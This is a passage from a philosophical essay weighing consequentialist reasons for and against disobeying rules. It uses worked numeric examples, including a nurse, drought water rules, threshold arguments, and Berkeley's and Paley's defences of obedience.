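Suppose ten colleagues see the nurse refuse, and each becomes ten percentage points more likely to break some rule. On average, that produces one extra violation. Suppose also that a careless violation does 6 units of harm and a justified one does 10 units of good. If three-quarters of the extra violations are careless, the expected loss is (0.75 × 6) − (0.25 × 10) = 2. If only half are careless, the expected gain is 2. The nurse can influence this proportion by explaining why she objects to this rule in particular. She should worry more if her colleagues are tired and looking for shortcuts.

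### Confidence that others will keep the rules

People keep many rules partly because they expect others to keep them. A man who thinks all his neighbors cheat on their taxes may feel like a fool for paying his own. One person's disobedience can therefore weaken a rule even among people who would otherwise have had no wish to break it.

Beliefs about how much others cheat can also affect whether people expect wrongdoing to be punished. *Local norms of cheating and the cultural evolution of crime and punishment* found this effect in one of two urban neighborhoods, where residents who learned that their neighbors believed there was little cheating were much more likely to expect someone to punish antisocial behavior. In the other neighborhood, the researchers tested for a drop in expected punishment but found no reliable one, and they could not explain the difference.

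A single violation changes expectations only if it surprises people. Drivers already know that other drivers speed, so they learn nothing from seeing one more do it. But nurses who have always trusted their ward's records will learn much from one false entry. As *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* points out, people hide many violations, including tax evasion. Others have to guess how common these violations are, and a case that becomes public may change their guess.

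Disobedience could also weaken the belief that an authority has a right to direct people. The psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) is the classic study of whether this belief affects compliance. Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate said they broke everyday laws less often, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to get caught. A meta-analysis by Glenn Walters and Colin Bolger (2019) also found that belief in legitimacy is associated with compliance.

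These findings are mostly correlations, and many rely on people's own reports of how often they break the law. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) that researchers had not shown that treating people more fairly makes them obey more. Even if belief in legitimacy does cause compliance, that doesn't show that one person's refusal weakens the belief. Tyler thought that legitimacy comes largely from how fairly officials treat people. If so, a hospital that bullies an objector may damage its own authority more than the objector does.

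### Other people's plans

Rules also let people plan without checking everything themselves, as when the night staff assume that no catheter on the ward is older than 96 hours. A nurse who leaves one in for six days makes that assumption false, and a doctor looking for the source of a patient's fever may rule out the catheter too soon.

This harm belongs in S because the night staff would not have relied on the 96-hour limit if the hospital had permitted longer use. The harm is worse if nobody knows about the disobedience, since people who know can adjust. For example, a note on the chart saying that the catheter is six days old would remove most of the danger.

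The size of the harm depends on how many people rely on the rule and how easily they can check whether others are following it. Diana's speeding on an empty road upsets few people's plans. If she drove the wrong way down a one-way street, she would endanger anyone who came around the corner, however good her reasons.

### How the authority and other people react

An authority may respond to disobedience by becoming harsher toward everyone. David Hume worried that kings who feared a rebellion would do this, and it can also happen on a hospital ward. If managers find that one nurse ignored the schedule, they may make every nurse photograph each catheter and get a second signature. They are more likely to do this if they think many other nurses are ignoring the schedule, or if they cannot tell who is.

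The nurse may also lose influence. In the traffic-light experiment, Gächter and colleagues asked 99 people how others would see someone who broke the rule, and about 90% expected disapproval, although breaking it hurt nobody. Such disapproval could make it harder for the nurse to win support for later improvements. Suppose the infection-control committee has a 25% chance of later accepting her proposal if she obeys and a 10% chance if she refuses. If the change she proposes is worth 40 units, refusing lowers the expected total by 6 units through lost influence, even if nobody copies her.

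Disobedience damages trust most in close relationships. Greenawalt observes that a teenager who disobeys her parents is likely to cover it up with lies and to talk to them less. Most undiscovered lawbreaking does no such damage, because the lawbreaker and the officials have no personal relationship. Relationships on a hospital ward are somewhere in between. Refusal can also increase trust, for example among patients who learn that a nurse took a risk for them.

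Sometimes the authority punishes people other than the one who disobeys. Crito asked Socrates whether he was afraid that his friends would lose their property, or worse, for helping him escape. Socrates said this was one of his fears, and Crito told him to ignore it because the friends were willing to take the risk. A consequentialist would still count their losses, but would also count how much they wanted Socrates to live.

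An authority is most likely to punish third parties when it cannot find the person responsible, or when it thinks that threatening his family will work better than threatening him. In an occupied village where soldiers shoot ten hostages for every act of sabotage, these deaths may outweigh everything else. The soldiers are to blame, but a saboteur who can predict the shootings has to include them in S.

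### The agent's own habits

Disobeying may also change the person who does it, even if nobody else finds out. A nurse who skips one rule for a good reason may skip the next one for a slightly worse reason. She may also stop asking how confident she is. In the original example she needed to be more than 92% sure that her procedure was better, but after a few successes 70% might feel like enough.

There is little direct evidence that a justified exception changes people's willingness to follow rules. Gächter and colleagues describe an experiment with a different pointless rule, in which the same people took part twice, a month apart. The first time, 60.8% followed the rule, and the second time 62.2% did. Individuals also tended to behave the same way both times. This suggests that this willingness is fairly stable, but it does not show whether such an exception would change it.

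Obedience can become a bad habit too. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick noted in *The Methods of Ethics* that civilized people generally agree on a vague habit of obeying laws as such, even bad ones, but disagree as soon as they try to state a principle behind it. Someone who has never refused an order may find it very hard to refuse a monstrous one. The effect on the nurse's habits could therefore count for disobedience or against it. She is best placed to judge which, although she has an obvious interest in thinking that her own exceptions are harmless.

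### Warnings, exposure and protection

Disobedience can warn an authority that a directive is causing trouble, as well as encourage other objectors. Both effects count toward B, the expected good from the side effects of disobedience. A complaint carries little risk, so a manager may reasonably wonder how serious the nurse is. If she risks her job by refusing, the manager learns that she is very serious. The warning works only if the manager finds out about the refusal and can tell it apart from laziness. A nurse who does the extra work of checking each catheter daily will be more convincing than one who does less.

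Refusal can also expose a fault that the authority had ignored or hidden. If the hospital disciplines the nurse, it may have to explain at a hearing why it chose 96 hours. The hearing may reveal that nobody remembers the reason, or the hospital may produce good evidence about bloodstream infections, in which case the nurse learns that she was wrong, which is also useful. Exposing a fault does not guarantee that anyone will fix it, and claims about how defiance affects reform and public opinion need their own evidence.

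Protecting victims is often the main reason to disobey, but most of this benefit belongs in G, the shortfall. Greenawalt mentions people who broke the law to help slaves escape to the northern United States. The fugitive's freedom belongs in G because it would have been just as valuable if the law had permitted the help. B includes only the extra protection that comes from the defiance, as when slave catchers start avoiding a town known for resisting them.

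### Disobeying in secret

The nurse could leave the catheters in and record them as replaced. Secrecy would prevent some side effects and make others worse, and the outcome depends largely on whether the secret lasts.

| Side effect | Open refusal | Secret that lasts | Secret that comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Colleagues may copy the refusal | None | Colleagues may copy the deception |
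| Confidence in the rules | May fall | Unchanged | Falls further, as people wonder what else is false |
| Other people's plans | They can adjust | They rely on false records | They can adjust, but too late for some patients |
| Harsher rules for everyone | Possible | None | Likely |
| The nurse's influence | She loses some | She keeps it | She loses most of it |
| Punishment of others | Possible | None | Possible, especially for anyone who helped |
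| The nurse's habits | Practice in refusing | Practice in lying | Practice in lying |
| Warning to the hospital | Clear | None | The hospital sees fraud, not an objection |

The chance of exposure grows with each false entry. If each has a 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of twenty will be discovered is about 18%. Once the hospital discovers one, it will have reason to doubt the nurse's other entries and any evidence the nurse has offered against the rule.

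Secrecy is still sometimes the better choice. A family hiding a fugitive cannot announce it without giving the fugitive away. The family gives up the chance to warn the government or inspire the neighbors, but the fugitive's safety matters much more.

Sidgwick argued that, for a utilitarian, it may be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do openly. If an act's rightness depends on its effects, and doing it openly leads others to follow a bad example, then hiding it can make a wrong act right. He added that most people would misuse this doctrine, and that utilitarians should therefore keep it fairly secret too.

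People who break rules in secret tend to be overconfident that nobody will find out, and they usually have something to gain. Sidgwick could accept this, since it shows only that the exceptions are rarer than people think. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Bentham hoped that people would improve their estimates of harm by arguing about them, but no one can argue with a nurse about a decision she has hidden, so she may never learn if she is wrong about the infections.

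Another objection is that people will trust each other less once they know that others think this way. Greenawalt describes an argument by the legal philosopher John Finnis about promises. Suppose people feel free to break a promise whenever the person they made it to has died or will never find out. Even if each breach stays hidden, people will learn of the attitude, and soon nobody will rely on a promise that has to be carried out after their death. Sidgwick would answer that utilitarians should therefore keep quiet about the doctrine.

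Many critics find that answer worse than the original problem. John Rawls required that people be able to announce and teach moral principles publicly, and Sidgwick's doctrine fails this test by design. Bernard Williams called the outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suits an elite that manages everyone else by a morality it does not believe. A consequentialist can reply that Rawls's condition is a good one for a society's shared moral code, but that an act such as hiding a fugitive can be right even if the agent could not do it in public.

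But the family hiding the fugitive can be open about nearly everything except the address. They could say publicly that people should hide fugitives, and their hiding place would still work. If the nurse said publicly that nurses should falsify charts when they disagree with a rule, doctors would stop trusting the charts. Her deception works only as long as others believe that nurses don't do this.

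## Can one person's disobedience make a difference?

People can break many laws without anyone noticing, copying them or relying on their obedience. Some of these laws exist because it would be disastrous if many people broke them. Klosko (1990), in *Parfit's Moral Arithmetic and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, gives two examples. In the first, Greene owes a few thousand dollars in tax to a government that spends hundreds of billions a year. If he keeps the money, the government won't miss it, and he can spend it on his family or give it to a good cause. In the second, Greene's city has a drought, and the law forbids residents to wash dishes more than once a day. Dirty dishes bother him and might make his family ill, and the few gallons he would use make no noticeable difference to a large city.

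Greene can reason that his saving water will make no difference, because either enough other people will save it without him or too few will for his help to prevent a shortage. Selfish people often argue this way, but Greene may care about everyone in the city equally and still conclude that a second wash does some good and no harm. An act consequentialist seems bound to agree with him, even though the city will run out of water if everyone follows the same reasoning.

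Greene thinks his act has no marginal effect, meaning that it makes no difference given what everyone else does. If he is wrong about the water, the harm reduces G, the shortfall, because the reservoir would be just as low if the city had permitted the second wash. If he is wrong about the effect on public order, the harm adds to S.

### Small chances of large effects

A small chance can matter if the stakes are large enough. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used the example of an American presidential election. On one estimate, a voter in a large state that either candidate might win has about one chance in 100 million of deciding the result. The expected value of voting for the better candidate is then

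(average net benefit per American × number of Americans) ÷ 100 million − the costs of voting.

Parfit put the population at 200 million, so the vote is worthwhile if the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting. If that burden is 10 units and the average benefit is 6, the expected net benefit of the vote is 2 × 6 − 10 = 2 units.

He also imagined nuclear engineers who ignore one-in-a-million chances. If a hundred reactors each have a thousand components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, there will be a catastrophe about every ten days.

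Philosophers still argue about the voting case. Barnett, in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, quotes Jason Brennan's estimate that the expected benefit of a typical vote is far less than a millionth of a penny. Barnett thinks voting is rational if the average benefit is at least twice the individual's cost and the chance of casting the deciding vote is not too small. Amir Liron and David Enoch argue in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that the case for voting to change the outcome is weaker than it may seem. That case is much weaker when voters reliably know that one candidate is well ahead, because a tie is then almost impossible.

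In 1987 Christopher McMahon extended Parfit's reasoning to obeying the law. He imagined an anarchist who wants what is best for everyone. She should expect people to lose far more from a slide into a state of nature, with no government at all, than from electing the worse of two typical candidates. McMahon concluded that she should obey even if her disobedience has only a one in 100 million chance of setting off the slide.

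McMahon admitted that any estimate of the chance that a petty violation will bring down the state was speculative, but one in 100 million is much too high. If Americans commit 100 million petty violations a day, fewer than one for every three people, that chance would produce about one collapse a day. For one collapse a century, the average chance would have to be more than 36,000 times smaller. Nothing suggests that speeding has ever brought down a state, so even that is an upper limit.

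### Every Tth violation

A law can also have many smaller thresholds. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Only every 25th purchase makes him order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens he has sold has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm, which averages out to one chicken per purchase.

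The same reasoning works for disobedience. Suppose nothing happens until the Tth violation, which does T × h units of harm, and then the count starts again. If the agent is equally likely to be at any point in the cycle, the chance that hers is the Tth violation is 1/T, so

expected harm = (1/T) × (T × h) = h.

T cancels out, so it doesn't matter how rare the thresholds are. Suppose every 1,000 forbidden washes force Greene's city to buy another trainload of water, leaving the residents 3,000 units worse off. Then h is 3. If a second wash is worth 2 units to Greene's family, he should leave the dishes until tomorrow, even though washing them now has a 99.9% chance of doing no harm.

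Kagan adds that a customer's place in line doesn't matter. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them affects the number of crates, not even the 50th, because the next customer would have become the 50th if she had stayed away. If exactly 50 people buy chickens, all 50 make a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any of them had stayed away. A customer who doesn't know how many others will come still has a 1-in-25 chance of being in a group whose size is a multiple of 25.

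### Does public order have a trigger?

Klosko accepts Parfit's reasoning about elections but denies that it applies to most laws. An election has two possible results with nothing in between, and a single vote can decide which one happens. A lawn that people keep walking across, by contrast, goes gradually from perfect to bare. One can divide the damage into stages, but where each begins is partly arbitrary, and the difference between one stage and the next may be slight.

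Suppose Haddock takes a shortcut across the lawn. His crossing does too little damage to see and doesn't lead anyone else to cross. Klosko concludes that Haddock cannot move the lawn from one stage of damage to the next, let alone ruin it. Many others would have to cross too, and if they did, the lawn would look the same whether or not he crossed.

Klosko thinks the rule of law breaks down in the same way, through a long series of stages between peace and a war of all against all. On his view, the chance that Haddock's disobedience triggers even one stage is zero, not one in 100 million, so the expected harm is zero however great the harm of a breakdown would be. He allows for exceptions, such as civil disobedience by someone as famous as Martin Luther King, or a flagrant crime that sets off a riot in a tense city. But evading a tax or ignoring a pollution law is rarely so dramatic.

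The problem with this objection is that the total harm done by 10,000 crossings is the sum of the harm each one adds to the damage already done. If each added nothing, the lawn would be undamaged. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes Allan Gibbard making this point in 1971 about people who cheat on a shared gas supply. Either some crossings push the lawn into a worse stage, in which case Haddock's might be one of them, or each crossing does a little damage. As Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), the expected value is much the same either way.

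Klosko could reply that damage too small to notice does no harm. Parfit tested this idea by imagining a thousand thirsty men in a desert and a thousand people who each have a pint of water to pour into a shared cart. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once the cart holds a hundred pints, no man could notice the effect of one more. If unnoticeable benefits were not benefits, adding the other 900 pints one at a time would never relieve anyone's thirst, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people should not ignore such effects but found Parfit's arguments for that view highly questionable.

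Kagan doubts that pain can be unnoticeable, so he argues that some of the steps from no pain to pain must be noticeable. A torture machine might have 1,000 switches, each of which adds a tiny amount of current. The victim says he is not in pain when no switches are on, and says he is when all of them are on. His answer must change at some point, so at least one switch affects how he feels.

Julia Nefsky objected that Kagan dismissed the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which no single grain of sand seems to turn a few grains into a heap. Gunnemyr (*Making a vague difference*, 2024) thinks Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but didn't show that his conclusion was false. Hedden gives a simpler argument in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. If every setting on the machine were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. The victim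 may be unable to tell two neighboring settings apart, but that doesn't make them equally painful.

Klosko's own numbers also count against his argument. He imagines a society of 100,000 people in which each person loses 2 units by obeying the pollution laws, and he later uses the same figures for obeying the law in general. The last column of the table follows from his totals.

| People disobeying | Total harm | Equal share per violator | Average harm added by each violation since the previous row |
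|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30,000 | 400,000 | 13.3 | 13.8 |
| 40,000 | 800,000 | 20 | 40 |
| 90,000 | 25,600,000 | 284 | 496 |

Klosko says that a consequentialist who looks only at marginal effects cannot condemn Haddock's disobedience when 30,000 others disobey, because his own pollution is imperceptible. But the next 10,000 violations add 400,000 units of harm, an average of 40 per violation. Spread over 100,000 people, 40 units is 0.0004 units per person, which nobody would notice, but the total is still 20 times what Haddock gains.

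### Knowing that the threshold is far away

Budolfson has a better objection to the threshold argument. He accepts that thresholds exist but denies that people are equally likely to be anywhere between them. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbor burns the rest. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000. Someone who knows this should expect buying a shirt to have essentially no effect on how many Richard prints. If monthly sales follow a bell curve centered on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, one purchase adds about 0.00000006 of a shirt to expected production.

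Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers. Shops sell old meat for dog food, and in bad times ranchers feed their cattle less instead of raising fewer. He concludes that the expected effect of one purchase is usually much closer to zero than to the average effect.

Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds farther apart without removing them, and that a larger gap usually means a larger effect when someone crosses one. Ranchers who earn less this year will also have less to spend on cattle next year, and some may leave the business. Even industry experts don't know where the thresholds are, so an ordinary shopper can't assume she is far from one. Alastair Norcross also argues that the attacks on the expected-value argument fail.

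Both could be right, depending on how much the agent knows. Suppose again that there is a threshold at every 1,000 forbidden washes, and that Greene's guess about the number of other washes follows a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 500, the expected harm of his wash is within 2% of h, wherever the curve is centered. If the standard deviation is 100, the expected harm is about 0.00003 × h when the curve is centered halfway between two thresholds, and about 4 × h when it is centered on one. Better information usually lowers the expected harm of disobeying, which gives people an excuse, but it can raise the expected harm if it shows that the total is probably close to a threshold.

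Few people know nearly that much about how many others are breaking a law. The law itself may also be evidence. A drought law, for example, suggests that the buffer is nearly gone, because cities seldom ration water when their reservoirs are full. Gibbard thought that an act utilitarian would cooperate if the gas system was likely to be under strain even if everyone cooperated.

### Three walkers and four

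Sometimes people do know that their act will make no difference. Klosko describes a patch of grass worth 10 units, which three people can destroy by crossing at the same time, although one or two would do no damage. If Tinker, Evers and Chance cross together, each of them does 10 units of harm, because the grass would have survived if any one of them had stayed off it. The individual harms add up to 30, although the grass was worth only 10. If Quinn crosses with them, the grass is still destroyed, but each of the four does no harm, because the other three would have destroyed it anyway.

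Klosko doesn't think this arithmetic is mistaken. The marginal effects of separate acts need not add up to the effect of the group. But the arithmetic excuses all four walkers.

How good their excuse is depends on what they knew. If Quinn thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of crossing, the chance that exactly two of them cross is 3/8, so the expected harm of his crossing is 3.75 units. If he is 99% sure that each will cross, the expected harm is about 0.3 units.

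One could instead divide the harm equally, so that each of the three walkers does 3⅓ units and each of the four does 2½. These shares add up to the total harm, but dividing outcomes this way can lead to terrible decisions. Parfit imagined a hundred people who will die unless four rescuers all help. One of the four could go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. If he counted only his equal share of the joint rescue, 25 lives, he would leave to save the fifty, and fifty more people would die than if he stayed.

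In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act itself does none. He imagined two people who shoot someone at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed the victim on its own. Neither shooter changes whether the victim dies, but it would be absurd to say that neither acts wrongly. He later used the same principle to condemn a thousand torturers who each make the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse.

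Klosko argues that the shooting doesn't support such a broad principle. Each bullet was enough to kill, while one car's exhaust does noticeable harm only in combination with the exhaust of many others. The two shooters act "together" only in the sense that they fire at the same time. A narrower principle would cover their case, namely that an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that were each sufficient to cause the harm. Klosko also objects that Parfit never explains how much of the group's harm to attribute to each member. If the answer is an equal share, the rescue example counts against Parfit's own principle.

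Parfit had already changed his mind in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), where he says that consequentialists never need to appeal to what people do together. If neither shooter knows about the other, each acts wrongly because he has good reason to believe that he will be killing someone. As for the thirsty men, every pint helps while the water cart has room, but once it is full nobody has a reason to add another, because the cart will only overflow.

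Chappell seems right to argue in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm whatever one person does, that person can sensibly not bother cooperating, and the fault lies with the others. But Quinn and his friends can't use this excuse if they agreed beforehand to cross together, because each one's agreement made the others more likely to cross.

### Harrod, Lyons and what everyone does

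In 1936 the economist Roy Harrod suggested judging some acts by what would happen if people did the same on all similar occasions. He had in mind acts whose total effect grows faster than the number of acts. In Klosko's figures, for example, 40,000 violations are 40 times as many as 1,000 but do 1,600 times as much harm. A single violation looks harmless, but the result is a catastrophe if people commit it on every similar occasion.

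The faster growth is a reason to ask how many people are already disobeying, not to assume that everyone will. Harrod's test gives the same answer whether 30,000 others disobey or only a few hundred do, but on Klosko's figures, the harm of a violation outweighs its benefit to the violator only in the first case.

Klosko points to a worse problem with judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it. If everyone in Nazi Germany had protested publicly, the results might have been excellent, so this test would require a person to protest even if no one else did. But someone protesting alone would probably have achieved nothing and suffered terribly.

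Describing the act more narrowly can change the answer, as it did for Diana, the sober driver at four in the morning. "Protesting when hardly anyone else will" is a different act from "protesting". But David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that an adequate description must cover everything that affects the outcome, including what others do, so this kind of generalization gives the same answers as act consequentialism. Klosko thinks Lyons's argument fails, but anyone who defends Harrod's test still has to say which facts about other people the description may leave out. Another possible remedy is to test rules instead of acts.

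### Is free-riding wrong because it is unfair?

Lyons thought utilitarians also needed a principle of fairness. Klosko agrees that fairness explains the cases in which disobedience does almost no harm. In his example, if only 1,000 people ignore the pollution laws, they gain 2,000 units of benefit and do 500 units of harm, so the total outcome is better by 1,500. Klosko still thinks they act wrongly, for much the same reason that Greenawalt gave in the case of Peter and the river.

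A consequentialist can reply that making the thousand obey would leave the community 1,500 units worse off. It would be better to give the exemptions to the people who need them most, such as those who can't afford to repair their cars. If she counts unfairness as bad in itself, and it makes each case of free-riding more than 1.5 units worse, the thousand should obey. But if obeying became burdensome enough, she would have to exempt them again.

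Jonathan Glover objected that this kind of fairness sometimes protects nobody. Suppose eight people need to get a car up a hill and six are enough to push it. If two sit down, the others have to push harder, which is unfair. But when someone stays home on election day, the other voters don't have to do any extra work.

Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, thinks Glover misses the point that people should do their share of what the group ought to do. But she raises a different problem for this view. Suppose one of the people pushing the car is as weak as a two-year-old. If his pushing only tires him out and makes no difference to the car or to anyone else's effort, it is hard to see how it could be his fair share of the work.

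The same goes for the water cart. If one pint does nothing for the thirsty men, fairness may give its owner a reason not to enjoy it while others go without, but pouring it on the ground would satisfy that reason just as well. Nefsky thinks people do have a reason to put the water in the cart, but that fairness cannot explain that reason until someone shows that the pint helps. If she is right, fairness cannot replace an account of what one act contributes. Greene should save water because his city needs it, and fairness may then be a further reason not to leave the work to his neighbors.

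### Where the cost is real

Disobedience does harm in expectation when it uses up or damages something people need, whether or not anyone finds out. A car driven despite a ban pollutes the air even if no one sees it. Overfishing a lake or drawing water in a drought also does harm unseen, and one more violation can do much more harm than the average one if many people are already disobeying.

One person's tax evasion can do harm even if few others evade. If Greene keeps $5,000 he owes in tax, the government must spend less, borrow more or raise the money from someone else. How much harm this does depends on what the government would have done with the money. If Greene would give it to a charity that does much more good with it, he has a stronger argument for keeping it. But he must also take into account the risk of getting caught and the temptation to overestimate his own generosity.

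The expected harm is close to zero when the agent has good evidence that the nearest threshold is far away, or that others have already done all the damage. It is also close to zero when nobody will ever discover the violation and it harms nothing except, supposedly, respect for the law. Unlike a footstep, which wears down the grass even if no one sees it, a secret violation can weaken public order only by changing what people know, expect or do. If a man secretly ignores a pointless registration rule and this changes nothing else, he makes no small contribution to collapse that could be multiplied by a large number. Klosko is therefore right that such arithmetic cannot support a general obligation to obey the law, although he is wrong about pollution.

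The same arithmetic applies to B, the good side effects. Suppose a hospital reconsiders a rule after every 20 refusals, and each review is worth 40 units on average. A nurse who doesn't know how many colleagues have refused should count her refusal as worth 2 units, even though it will probably change nothing. If she knows that she is the first to refuse and that nobody else is likely to follow, she should count it as worth almost nothing.

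## Should one decide case by case or follow a rule of obedience?

So far we have assessed each directive separately. Someone who calculates badly, or does it while angry or tired, might do better to adopt a rule in advance and stick to it. In *Passive Obedience* (1712), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley defended a very strict rule of this kind, that subjects must never use force against the supreme power in their country, however badly it treats them.

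### Berkeley's rule

Berkeley started from a view very close to utilitarianism. He reasoned that God is good and lacks nothing, so God must want people to promote the well-being of everyone, in all nations and ages. People could try to do this either by doing whatever seemed best for the public on each occasion, or by keeping to fixed rules that would benefit mankind if everyone followed them.

Berkeley had two objections to deciding case by case. The first was that people can't reliably work out an act's consequences. Good people often lack judgment, even wise people don't know all the hidden circumstances, and the calculation would take too long to be of any use, whereas it is fairly easy to tell whether an act breaks a rule. The second was that if everyone decided case by case, nobody could judge anyone else's conduct. If a man committed perjury because he thought it would serve the public,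 observers could not tell whether he had done wrong, because his rule would be "buried in his own breast."

Berkeley thought private judgment was especially unreliable about revolt, because a person needs intelligence, leisure, education, impartiality and a thorough knowledge of the kingdom to know whether resistance will do more good than submission. Seventy-three years later, Paley left the same decision to "every man for himself."

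Berkeley recognized that people also need private judgment to work out what the rules are, but he argued that they disagree much less about general rules than about particular cases, where their own interests distort their view. This is plausible for a rule against stealing, but less so for a rule against resisting tyrants, which Berkeley wrote to defend because "men of parts and learning" rejected it.

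Berkeley thought the public good should determine which rules people have, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule." He compared moral rules to the laws of nature. God does not suspend gravity to save a prince who falls off a cliff, even if the welfare of a whole kingdom depends on the prince's life. This comparison will persuade only readers who already think that people should copy God's way of running the world.

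Berkeley allowed exceptions to commands because they can conflict, as when a person must choose between visiting a sick friend and keeping an appointment. He allowed no exceptions to prohibitions because a person can obey all of them at once by doing nothing. "Do not resist the supreme power" is a prohibition, so he concluded that it holds always and everywhere.

Even if one can obey every prohibition, doing so may not be best. Häyry and Häyry (1994) point out in *Obedience to Rules and Berkeley's Theological Utilitarianism* that utilitarians have traditionally treated acts and omissions alike. A utilitarian who stands by while a tyrant kills thousands has to count those deaths.

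Berkeley's distinction leaves room for disobedience. If the government orders a subject to do something that God forbids, the subject should refuse and accept the punishment without a fight. Berkeley prohibited only force, but he prohibited it even if the oppression was unbearable and a revolt was sure to succeed. He reasoned that a queen who saved her kingdom from foreign rule by conceiving an heir with a lover would still be guilty of adultery.

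Berkeley did say that nobody has to submit to madmen or usurpers, but he thought this only defined who counts as the supreme power. It did not suspend the duty to obey whenever obedience would do too much harm. Rickless (2016), in *The Nature, Grounds, and Limits of Berkeley's Argument for Passive Obedience*, argues that these exclusions undo the rule. Because mad kings seldom admit they are mad, subjects have to judge from their conduct, and people who hate a king's decisions will be quick to call him insane. And if a usurper has no claim to obedience because he broke the moral law to gain power, it is hard to see why a tyrant who breaks it while in power should keep his claim.

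A more basic problem is that Berkeley chose the rule by asking what would happen if everyone practiced obedience together "with all other virtues." That world would have no tyrants, so a rule that worked perfectly there might be terrible for the subjects of a real tyrant. Berkeley answered that their suffering comes from the ruler's vices and is only an accidental consequence of the rule. Rickless replies that if one set of rules leads to worse results than another when real people follow it, God presumably doesn't want them to. That seems right, and a consequentialist can reject the worse rules for the same reason without appealing to God.

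### Was Berkeley a rule utilitarian?

Rule consequentialists judge an act right or wrong by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcomes. Many scholars consider Berkeley an early rule utilitarian, but Rickless argues that he was an act utilitarian who thought people were more likely to act rightly if they followed rules. On this interpretation, the standard that makes an act right differs from the procedure a person should use to decide what to do. A landing is good if the plane comes down safely, but a pilot is more likely to land safely by following a checklist than by thinking about safety in general.

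The two interpretations differ about people who break the rule and succeed. If Rickless is correct, a rebel who frees his country at little cost did the right thing, although he used a bad method of deciding. If Berkeley was a rule utilitarian, the rebel did wrong. Berkeley's text seems to support the second view. He called it bad reasoning to infer that an act is lawful because it does much good and no harm in one case, and he condemned rebellion even when deliverance was certain. Rickless admits that the answer "isn't crystal clear."

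### Paley's general consequences

Paley also thought that utility required general rules. In *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy*, he answered the objection that utility would sometimes justify murder, as when a rich man uses his estate to oppress the whole neighborhood and his heir is kind and generous. Paley argued that killing the rich man has two kinds of bad consequences. Its particular consequences are his death, his fear and his family's grief. Its general consequence is the violation of the useful rule that only public authority may put people to death for their crimes.

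Paley estimated the general consequence of an act by asking what would happen if people were generally permitted to do the same. A forged guinea costs the person who accepts it a guinea at most, but if everyone were allowed to forge guineas, money would be useless. Likewise, anyone who excuses an assassin for killing a man he considers harmful must excuse everyone who kills for that reason.

"Consequence" is a misleading word for this, because the assassin's blow doesn't cause a general permission to kill, any more than Socrates' escape would have caused every other convict to escape. Paley noticed the difficulty when he considered an act so secret that it sets no example. He replied that excusing it would establish a rule that secrecy justifies anything, and that God will reveal all secret acts at the Last Judgment, where they will become examples. Someone who doesn't believe in the Last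 Judgment can use only the first reply, which again describes what would happen if people generally accepted the excuse.

Paley's argument is much better as advice to a legislator than as advice to an assassin, who isn't making law for anyone. "You cannot permit one action and forbid another," Paley wrote, unless you can show a difference between them. A legislator who excuses one assassin will have to excuse others who give the same justification, and will be responsible for the results.

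Oddly, Paley did not extend this reasoning to revolt, although angry subjects can make the same mistakes as angry assassins.

### Why a rule can win

Suppose that over her career the nurse meets 100 directives that she thinks it would be better to disobey, even after allowing for side effects. She is right about 60 of them, and disobeying those gains 5 units each. She is wrong about the other 40, and disobeying those loses 10 units each. If she acts on her judgment every time, the total is

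(60 × 5) − (40 × 10) = −100.

If she always obeys, the total is 0, which is better than the result of following her own judgment, even though her judgment is right more often than not. Because a mistake does twice as much harm as a success does good, she would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time to do better than by always obeying.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made a similar argument about judges in *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991). He held that a procedure expected to produce six moral mistakes in a thousand decisions is better than one expected to produce ten, even if it sometimes forces a judge to reach a plainly wrong result. He compared rejecting a rule because of one bad result to seeing someone throw a double six and concluding that twelve is a more likely total than seven.

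The size of the mistakes matters as well as the number. The nurse makes 60 mistakes if she always obeys, compared with 40 if she uses her judgment. Always obeying still does less harm in total, because each mistake she makes that way does only 5 units of harm.

Suppose she also receives five directives that seem gravely and obviously harmful, such as an order to give a patient ten times the normal dose of a drug. She is right about four of them, and disobeying each of those gains 40 units. The fifth is a false alarm, and disobeying it loses 10. Disobeying all five therefore gains 150.

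| Policy | 100 ordinary cases | 5 alarming cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every case | −100 | +150 | +50 |
| Always obey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obey unless grave harm is obvious | 0 | +150 | +150 |

The rule with an exception is best, and a rule without exceptions, like Berkeley's, is now the worst of the three. The exception works because the nurse can recognize the cases it covers. If she starts to see grave harm in ordinary directives too, she will lose 1 unit on average for each one she misclassifies, and if she misclassifies all 100, she will be judging every case again.

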